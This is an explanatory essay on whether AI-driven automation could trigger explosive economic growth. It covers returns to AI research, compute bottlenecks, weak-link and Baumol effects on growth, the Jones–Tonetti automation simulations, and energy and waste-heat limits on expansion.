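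To see where the condition comes from, suppose effective compute, the measure GATE uses, rises by 1%. Research effort on software then rises by $f_S$ percent, which eventually makes the software $f_S/\beta_S$ percent better. Hardware improves by $f_H/\beta_H$ percent in the same way. AI also produces more goods, and progress in other technology raises output further. Higher output pays for more buildings and equipment, so the last term is divided by $1-\alpha$. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, these two effects contribute the first and last terms. If the four terms add up to more than 1, a 1% increase in effective compute leads to a further increase of more than 1%.

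Davidson and colleagues put $\beta_S$ at about 1, $\beta_H$ at 0.2 and $\beta_A$ at 3.1. With $\alpha$ at a third, the condition gives these thresholds:

| What AI automates | Sum of the terms at full automation | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | Knife-edge at 100% |
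| Production only | 1 | Knife-edge at 100% |
| Other research only | 0.5 | Impossible |

Growth is steady on the knife-edge, where the sum is exactly 1. With fully automated software research, growth would be explosive if $\beta_S$ were slightly lower and would fade if it were slightly higher.

The thresholds are low mainly because $\beta_H$, the value for hardware, is so small. If it were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automating everything would rise from 13% to 29%, and hardware research alone would be on the knife-edge too. Feedback is also slowest in hardware, because a better design needs factories and data centers before anyone can use it.

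The thresholds are harder to meet than they sound. The simple form of the condition implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so AI's share of tasks is also its share of spending on them. If AI did 13% of the tasks in production, about 9% of world output would go to the owners of AI computing. With a lower σ, tasks that AI can't do would limit growth, though Davidson and colleagues found that explosive growth is still possible if automation advances fast enough.

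Crossing a threshold also doesn't mean that explosive growth is near. Suppose a single technology improves by 10% a year and the returns to research are 1.05. Progress accelerates, but it takes about 210 years to reach infinity in the equation. With returns of 1.5, it takes 30 years.

In their simulation, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Growth reached a singularity within six years. Under these assumptions, the four terms add up to about 1.32, including 1 from software and 0.25 from hardware. If $\beta_S$ were 1.5, the sum would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. The six-year result therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of $\beta_S$ and on the assumption that software research is already fully automated.

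### What a singularity means in a model

A singularity is a date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite, as in von Foerster's and Roodman's forecasts. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The equation may describe reality well for a while, but something will stop the process before that date. The six-year result is still useful because it implies that growth would become extremely fast sometime before that date, if the model still held.

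Ord also argues that singularities are harder to produce than these models suggest. In the standard equations, AI improves continuously, but in practice developers have to train each new system before it can help with the next. If this cycle always takes the same time, there can't be a singularity, however much AI improves in each cycle. Training the largest AI systems can take three months or more, so a singularity would require the cycle to become much shorter.

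Growth could still be extremely fast without a singularity. Suppose each generation takes three months, the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times, and the pattern continues. After two years, capability would have risen almost 70 billion-fold. Ord's argument therefore rules out a singularity more convincingly than it rules out a very large and sudden speedup, and the effect on the world economy depends on where the process stops.

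### How large are the returns to AI research?

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate the returns to research in three areas of AI. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Under the condition above, software research alone would become explosive once AI did 83% of it if returns were 1.2, or 53% if returns were 1.9.

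Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the returns stayed this high after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. This figure is sensitive to its inputs. If software efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and λ is 1, a tenfold speedup takes 1.7 years with returns of 1.9 but almost five years with returns of 1.2.

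*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compared a new estimate with earlier ones, including those of Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Field | Estimate by | Returns to research | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
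| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computing needed to run AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so the data can't tell us whether fully automated software research would accelerate or fade.

Tadepalli's calculation shows why the estimates are so uncertain. It divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate based mainly on how much less computing AI needed to reach a fixed score on a science test. Research effort, measured by the number of staff at leading AI companies, rose about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

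Both numbers are doubtful. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, estimates of progress in training efficiency alone range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole development process. With the same growth in staff, those rates would imply returns of 0.5 and 2.7. Staff numbers also leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If half the research budget went on computing, and research computing power grew 3.3-fold a year along with the total stock of AI chips, Tadepalli's estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

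In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to learn new ones fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, human work on the other tasks limits progress, even when returns to efficiency are high. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread a fixed amount of computing over more and more of them.

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That figure depends on the chosen ranges and leaves out some possible obstacles, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws. When the draws were ranked by efficiency progress, both conditions held in 85% of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency could therefore change the conclusion in either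 direction.

### Could computing power hold software research back?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting for experiments to run. But they might also think of better ideas, or find ways to test them with less computing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is closer to the truth. They used a total of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ between computing and research labor from the strength of that response.

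In the first version of their model, which treats all research computing the same, σ is about 2.6. At that value, AI labor can replace computing well enough for software research to accelerate, provided the returns to research are above 1.

In the second version, researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest AI models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated σ in this version is about zero, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. A software-only explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

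The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train models. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant over time, which could badly distort the second estimate. The one-third figure comes from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

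Small experiments could avoid the limit if they reliably showed what would work at full size, and researchers already use them this way to some extent. But in the second version, a fixed advantage from small experiments isn't enough, because the full-size models keep growing. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small experiments.

Even if software research needs more computing power, growth could still become explosive through better chips and higher investment. Each round of feedback would then take years instead of weeks or months, because companies would have to build the hardware. A shortage of computing power is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden jump in AI than against faster economic growth later this century.

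### Why another model finds almost no effect

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, appears to reach the opposite result. In its model of the American economy, which ends in 2030, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.07% to 0.61% by that year, even though AI does almost half of today's cognitive work in the most extreme scenario. Korinek also co-wrote the paper that gives the condition for explosive growth, so the difference comes from the assumptions rather than from a disagreement between researchers.

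In the Anthropic Institute model, AI increases research only by making the economy richer, and research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI. In the extreme scenario, when GDP is 32% higher, so is research effort. Because ideas get harder to find, that increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%. Most of the gain would take decades, and just 0.61% arrives by 2030.

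Davidson and colleagues treat software and hardware as separate technologies, and let progress in both increase the supply of AI researchers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use one stock of ideas, with much lower returns of about a third. Each of their scenarios sets in advance how fast AI improves, so new ideas don't make AI more capable in the model, and any gains from AI improving itself are already included in the assumed rate.

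We therefore can't tell from the Anthropic Institute result whether AI research will speed itself up, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. But the result suggests that AI software could improve enormously before medicine, construction or transport improved by nearly as much. With $\beta_A$ at 3.1, a tenfold increase in research on ordinary technology would eventually make that technology only about twice as good.

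### How much AI research is automated now?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

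Anthropic uses a broader measure, the share of research and development work that its AI completes with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues.

The two companies' figures are not comparable, and neither is exactly the $f_S$ in the condition for explosive growth. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and probably keep many that they expect the agents to fail. Completing 46% of the tasks handed over is therefore not the same as doing 46% of all research. In an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of code and experiments.

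Even if Anthropic's 26% applied to all AI software research, the software term would be about 0.26, far short of 1. Growth would become explosive only if AI also did about 11% of the tasks in production, hardware research and all other research.

Cunningham and colleagues checked this more directly by estimating how much each one-point rise in an index of AI's abilities increases the productivity of AI research. The increase has to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They roughly estimate that it has been 9% since the launch of coding agents. They think it is growing, so it may reach 15% soon, but their estimate relies on productivity gains reported by engineers and could be far off.

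### Why the world economy has not sped up yet

AI progress can speed up a lot while AI still does little of the world's work. Korinek and colleagues start by assuming that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the tasks in the American economy, but that people use it for only a tenth of the work on those tasks, or about 1.4% of all work. If AI makes that work about 40% more productive, total factor productivity rises by only about 0.3% in total. That is too small to stand out in annual growth, even for a country that uses AI heavily.

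The abilities that help AI companies most may also differ from those that help everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which improve AI research, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. An AI agent can test in minutes whether a program runs faster, and learn from thousands of attempts. Such feedback is much harder to gather on running a hospital or managing a building site. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time with only a small effect on world output.

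The acceleration could also end early. Suppose an AI system spends half its computing on each of two steps, and AI researchers know how to improve only one. Even if they cut that step's computing to zero, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. To raise world growth for decades, AI would have to keep improving the steps that limit it, and its gains would have to spread well beyond AI research.

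The economic part of the feedback has already begun inside AI companies, which use rising revenue to buy more chips. At that scale, it can speed up AI without noticeably changing GWP. The condition for explosive growth concerns a much larger version, in which AI raises the output of the whole economy and that output pays for more AI.

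## Can the tasks that machines do badly hold growth back?

Tasks that machines do badly can hold growth back for decades if the economy can't do without them. If machines became a billion times better than people at half of all work, people would still have to do the other half. How much these tasks slow growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and how long they slow it depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining work. Economists are unsure about both, and the same model can give 2.5% growth in 2075 or infinite income before 2060, depending on its inputs.

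### Weak links and the Baumol effect

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The other parts worked, but that made no difference. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer, who also wrote the paper on population and ideas, to propose a theory of production in which one bad step can ruin the value of all the others. Economists call such steps weak links. The weak links that matter for growth are essential tasks that improve slowly.

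Computing shows how much the tasks that machines do badly can limit productivity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that we each have access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

Weak links also change what people spend money on. When machines make something much cheaper, people buy more of it, but if σ is below 1 they spend less on it in total. A growing share of spending then goes to whatever still takes human time. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, although musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's.

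Suppose machine work and human work each account for half of all spending, machine work becomes 10% more productive every year, human work doesn't improve, and σ is 0.5. Productivity across the economy grows by about 5% a year at first. Growth then slows, even though machines keep improving at the same rate, because machine work becomes a smaller part of the economy. After 14 years, machine work accounts for a third of spending, and growth is a little over 3%. After 48 years, machines are 100 times as productive as at the start, but machine work accounts for 9% of spending, and growth is below 1%.

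### How much would infinitely good software add?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If $M$ is the output of those tasks and $H$ the output of all others, the task model is

$$Y^{-\rho} = aM^{-\rho} + bH^{-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights, and $\rho$ is positive because σ is below 1. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of spending. When $M$ becomes infinite, $M^{-\rho}$ becomes zero and only the last term remains. If the automated tasks used to take a share $s$ of spending, $Y^{-\rho}$ falls to $1-s$ times its old value. Output therefore rises by a factor of

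$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

When σ is 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If you spend a third of your travel time on a train, and the train becomes infinitely fast, the journey takes two-thirds as long and your average speed rises by half.

| What machines do infinitely well | Output gain if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
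| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Nine-tenths of GDP | 168% | 900% | 99,900% |

Cognitive work here means anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labor earns about two-thirds of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assumed that half of this goes to cognitive work.

The same technology adds 19% or 238% depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital, which mostly give elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. When wages rise, firms can use less of the tasks that people do or give some of those tasks to machines. The studies' estimates include both responses, so σ, which reflects only the first, should be lower.

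Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Charles Jones, who worked on both papers, seems to have used a lower value elsewhere. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes a calculation from an article Jones published last summer. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which now counts as half of the economy's inputs, and GDP still rises by only 19%. The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2.

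The formula assumes that people whose work is automated don't produce anything new, which leaves out a potentially large gain. If all the cognitive workers moved into other jobs, the remaining tasks might expand by up to half, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be as much as 78% instead of 19%. The real figure would be lower, because an accountant doesn't easily become a good electrician and the new electricians would need tools, but it would be well above 19% once people had time to retrain. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation gives larger gains than this one because it counts such moves.

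### What automation has contributed since 1950

In these examples the set of automated tasks is fixed, but in reality machines keep taking on new ones. To measure how much this has mattered for American productivity, Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines did over time. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

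Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 1.2% a year over that period. Jones and Tonetti split this into a part that would have happened anyway and a part that comes from machines improving faster than people:

$$1.2\% \approx -0.1\% + 0.35 \times 3.6\%$$

The 0.35 is capital's average share of income, and the 3.6% is how much faster machines improved at their tasks each year than people did at theirs. People hardly improved, apart from gains from more schooling, which the official figures had already removed. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today is much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than one in 1950.

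In this model, replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, which the worker would not have done.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at the same pace. Because of the Baumol effect, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened. If they are right, better machines would have raised productivity little without steadily taking over more tasks.

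The 87% loss depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If tasks had moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the machines' advantage over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the loss would almost disappear. The loss also depends on σ. It is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5, and a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that the use of ChatGPT was the main weakness in their results. That version put the machines' advantage at no less than 5 points a year in every sector and found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth.

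### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop. Better machines raise output, some of that output pays for research, and the new ideas improve machines until they are cheaper than people at more tasks. They set β, the difficulty of finding new ideas, to 3, the value supported by the work of Bloom and colleagues. The figures below are for American income per person and come from the March 2026 version of the paper.

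| | History continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the simulation that continues historical trends, growth speeds up, but so slowly that income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. The other simulation applies the American computer industry's rates of improvement and automation to the whole economy. Its growth starts at twice the long-run American rate, as if much of the change had already happened, so it is better read as a high-end scenario than as a forecast.

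Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need people. If machines eventually do everything, human labor no longer limits output, and growth explodes. If people always have to do a few percent of tasks, growth rises for a time and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assumed was 0.5% a year. Output still ends up much higher. With 5% of tasks left and σ at 0.3, the formula gives a 3.6-fold rise, before counting what workers add by moving into those tasks.

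In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth may then explode or settle at a finite rate, depending on how fast the share shrinks. In the version where history continues, growth would settle at 19% a year, but only in the very distant future. That rate also requires population to grow by 1% a year forever. With the 0.3% a year that the UN projects for the world until 2100, the same equation gives economic growth of less than 6% a year.

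If historical trends continue, the three cases are indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether a few tasks can resist automation forever would have almost no effect on growth this century. If all machines improve as fast as computers, the question starts to matter by the 2050s.

These numbers have changed with each version. In January, the gain in income by 2060 was 19% instead of 13%, and the feedback was just strong enough for growth to explode eventually if history continued. By March, the feedback was just too weak. Figures that Jones presented in May show slightly faster growth than the March version if history continues, and in the computer simulation the rate for 2040 rose from nearly 10% to 13%. The model seems reliable in showing that weak links slow an acceleration a great deal, but much less reliable on dates or on whether growth ends in an explosion.

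### Computing's small share of the economy

Jones and Tonetti also offer simple evidence that σ is below 1. Computers' share of American business income was about 3.7% before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and 4.3% at its peak. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. The price of computing fell faster than the quantity rose, as we would expect if computing and other inputs are hard to substitute for each other. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes a similar point with spending figures. Businesses invest at most about 4% of GDP in computer equipment and software, and households spend several times as much on restaurant meals as on computing.

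But computing's share of income should have fallen much further if σ were 0.3 and nothing else had changed. Suppose the price of computing fell 100-fold after 2000, which probably understates the drop. The share would have fallen by a factor of 25 with σ at 0.3, and by a factor of 10 with σ at 0.5. It actually fell by less than a third. Either firms found enough new tasks for computers to offset most of the fall, or σ is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti think.

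The figures therefore show that a technology can improve enormously without coming to dominate the economy, but they don't determine σ. They also come mostly from a time when computers needed people to tell them what to do. If AI takes over many tasks, its share of income should rise even if σ is low, and that would be an early sign that AI is affecting the economy differently from earlier computers.

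### Bottlenecks in research

The task model that Jones and Tonetti use grew out of a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who asked how automation could have gone on for so long while growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant. One answer is that each newly automated task raises capital's share, while falling prices for the tasks that machines already do offset this by lowering it. The chapter allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research, but bottlenecks may prevent it if some tasks remain unautomated.

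Benjamin Jones applied the same reasoning to research in a 2025 paper. AI can suggest a new drug in minutes, but somebody still has to make it, test it on animals and wait to see whether patients get better. If the steps that AI speeds up account for half the cost of research, making them infinitely productive raises research output by 35% when σ is 0.3, and doubles it when σ is 0.5. With β at 3, a one-time rise of 35% eventually makes technology only about 10% better, and a doubling makes it 26% better.

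Tasks that machines do badly probably hold back AI software less than medicine, materials and construction. For AI software, the main limit may be computing power for experiments. Korinek and colleagues expect physical tasks to keep limiting research even in their extreme scenario.

### When customers want a person

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. A better robot could presumably learn to do the wiring, but sports audiences are paying partly to watch a person. Jones suggests that people may choose to value art, music and sports because other people make or play them.

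No advance in AI would remove this weak link, because even a perfect machine isn't a person. As other goods become cheap, the Baumol effect would push more and more spending towards services performed by people, and the supply of human hours can't grow faster than the population.

How much a preference for human work limits growth depends on how strongly people hold to it when human work becomes expensive. If machine-made goods become 100 times cheaper relative to human time, hiring a human waiter will cost 100 times as many of those goods. Many diners might then settle for a robot, just as people already listen to recordings far more often than they hire musicians. If people switch this readily, σ between human and machine services is above 1 and the preference doesn't cap output. Parents may be much less willing to replace their children's teachers with machines.

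Even if some tasks always require people, the economy can grow a lot before it reaches the limit those tasks set. The table assumes that σ is 0.3, machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else, and everyone moves into the human tasks and does them equally well.

| Human tasks' share of GDP today | Total rise in output | Growth per year if this takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3.2-fold | 2.4% |
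| 10% | 18-fold | 5.9% |
| 5% | 48-fold | 8.1% |
| 1% | 480-fold | 13% |

The assumptions are generous, so these are upper limits. They suggest that a preference for human work would prevent growth of 30% from lasting fifty years but could easily allow growth of 5%, provided that only a small part of what people buy now is work they insist on having a person do. Official statistics might show less growth, because they give cheap goods a smaller weight as people spend less on them.

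### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti's equations help explain why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth can explode even with σ below 1, if automation advances fast enough. When capital's share of income is stable, growth in output per person is approximately

$$g \approx g_L + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $g_L$ is the rate at which people get better at their tasks and $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As machines take over tasks, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer weak links and get more of each done. At today's 1.7% a year, with σ at 0.3, this adds about 2.4 points to growth, and the human share of tasks halves every 41 years. For growth of 10%, if people themselves don't improve, it would have to halve about every 10 years. For growth of 30%, it would have to halve about every four.

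Fast growth is therefore possible with a low σ, but automation has to speed up a great deal, and keep going for the growth to last. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, for example, the rapid automation of cognitive work makes the American economy grow by 15% in 2030, even though σ is only 0.5 and people still do all the physical tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects faster automation. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at every task that growth depends on, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the industry data in Jones and Tonetti's paper, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect of machines that can learn many kinds of work. Its main evidence is that the evaluation group METR has measured a rapid increase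 in the length of tasks AI can complete.

This objection is serious for work on a computer. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on longer research tasks in seven months, and no one would have predicted that from the record since 1950. The argument is weaker for physical work, because the post assumes that the same progress will carry over to robots. Even if the software were ready, factories would have to build the robots, and a robot that can do a job in a laboratory isn't yet cheaper than a worker. A pace between the two simulations, 1.7% a year and nearly everything by 2030, seems more likely than either.

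In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) raises several objections to the model itself, based on the January version. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but inventors have good reason to work on the bottlenecks, because that work is the most profitable. Jones agrees that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. The model also treats all ideas as one stock, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. And it rules out people and machines doing a task together, though a nurse with a good AI assistant might become much faster at a job that no machine can do alone.

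More broadly, Coey objects that parameters estimated from the past may not stay the same once AI changes how research and production work. That could apply to σ. Over a year, a hospital can't do without its night nurses, but over thirty years people may redesign a service so that it no longer needs the difficult task. Elevators, for example, once needed operators, but now passengers press a button. Most of these changes would make growth faster than in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, though nobody has shown by how much. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

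Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but this is true only of the limit human labor puts on growth. If machines did everything, the slowest-improving machines would become the new weak links, and a low σ would make them just as hard to work around. In the same post, Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the main limits after 2030.

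## Would energy, materials or heat stop it?

Fast growth can't last forever, but physical limits don't rule it out this century. If energy use rises in step with output, the world economy could grow to roughly 30 to 100 times its present size before the heat from that energy warmed the planet by about 1°C. At 30% growth a year, it would reach that size in less than 20 years. Well before then, shortages of power, machinery and robots would probably delay a boom and slow it down.

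### Can growth go on forever?

Over the past century, world energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3% a year. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* extends that trend from a starting point of 18 trillion watts, using a rate of 2.3% because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. After a little over 400 years, people would use more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They would need the Sun's whole output after 1,300 years, and the output of every star in the Milky Way after 2,400. Nobody could collect the galaxy's energy in time, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

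Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* makes a similar calculation for output. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20 years.

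By the same test, growth of 30% a year could continue for about 620 years, so the number of atoms wouldn't stop it before 2100. Karnofsky concludes from the argument that growth of a few percent a year is temporary and could end in stagnation, collapse or explosive growth.

### Can value grow without more energy?

A common reply is that output measures value, not weight or heat. A better song or a more accurate diagnosis does not have to use more energy than a worse one, so output might keep growing after energy use has stopped growing.

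Karnofsky answered this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as a year of world output, and every atom in the galaxy were a person who felt that good all year. After about 9,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would have to produce even more value than that. He accepts that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but sees no good reason to expect a trend a few centuries old to last that long.

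Murphy's answer concerns a much nearer date. Suppose half of today's output depends heavily on physical resources, and the supply of those resources stops growing. If the economy still grows tenfold each century, the physical share of output falls to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then cost people almost nothing relative to their incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because people can't live without these things and would bid up their price.

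Whether limits on energy, materials or heat would stop growth depends on how much more energy and materials people want as they get richer. If most people already had enough food and heating, it wouldn't be strange for their spending on both to shrink to a tiny share of the total. If they kept wanting bigger houses and more flights, the fixed supply of energy and materials would hold output back. In Murphy's illustration, non-physical activities can't exceed 75% of the economy, so output only doubles after physical growth stops. With a ceiling of 95%, it would grow tenfold. Murphy calls the 75% figure arbitrary, and nobody knows the right one.

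The world uses less energy per unit of output every year, but the decline is too slow to stop total energy use from rising. Over the past 75 years or so, energy use has grown sixfold and the economy fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, which means energy use per unit of output fell by about 1.1% a year. From 2010 to 2023, output grew by 3.1% a year and energy demand by 1.4%, according to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*.

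Energy use per unit of output shows little sign of falling faster. The International Energy Agency's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025* (2025) reports that it fell by about 2% a year between 2010 and 2019 but only 1.3% a year since, with a 1.8% fall expected for 2025. If total energy use stopped growing and this trend continued, output could still grow by 1 to 2% a year, which would be respectable for a rich country but not an acceleration.

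Some improvements in energy efficiency must also end. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. But the economy can also save energy by changing what it produces, and AI may be an extreme case. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could improve about a million-fold and AI software about a trillion-fold. The energy needed for a given amount of thinking could therefore fall enormously, unlike the energy needed to make a tonne of steel.

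### How soon would fast growth run out of room?

People used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Spread over the year, that is a steady 19 TW. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Murphy's equation for the resulting temperature is

$$T = \left(\frac{S(1-a) + w}{4k}\right)^{1/4} + 33$$

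Here $T$ is the average surface temperature in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start from absolute zero. $S$ is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square meter, and $a$ is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 29%. $w$ is human energy use, in watts per square meter of the disk the Earth presents to the Sun. The constant $k$ relates temperature to radiated heat, and the last term adds 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect.

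The Earth absorbs about 122,600 TW of sunlight, 6,450 times as much as people use. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming it by 1°C would take 1.6% more heat, or about 1,900 TW. That is 100 times today's energy use.

The equation keeps the greenhouse effect constant. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, so about a third of that energy use would probably cause 1°C of warming. That is close to the Earth's current heat imbalance. Because of greenhouse gases, the Earth absorbs about one watt per square meter more than it radiates, or 510 TW in all. Murphy puts this at about ten times today's waste heat, but he divides the waste heat by the area of the Earth's disk, which is a quarter of its surface area. Using the full surface area for both gives a ratio of 27.

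The table shows how long energy use would take to reach each point if energy per unit of output stayed fixed.

| Human energy use reaches | Times today's use | At 3% growth | At 10% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's heat imbalance from greenhouse gases (510 TW) | 27 | 111 years | 35 years | 13 years |
| 1°C of direct warming (1,900 TW) | 100 | 156 years | 48 years | 18 years |
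| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs (122,600 TW) | 6,450 | 297 years | 92 years | 33 years |

Greater efficiency would delay these dates considerably at 3% growth but only slightly at 30%. If energy use per unit of output fell by 2% a year, the 33 years in the last row would become 36.

Switching from fuels to electricity would help more, but the saving could be made only once. Fossil fuels supply 86% of the world's energy, and about two-thirds of that is lost in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*. An economy that ran on solar electricity might therefore do everything today's economy does with about 8 TW instead of 19 TW. At 30% annual growth, energy use would be back to 19 TW in a little over three years.

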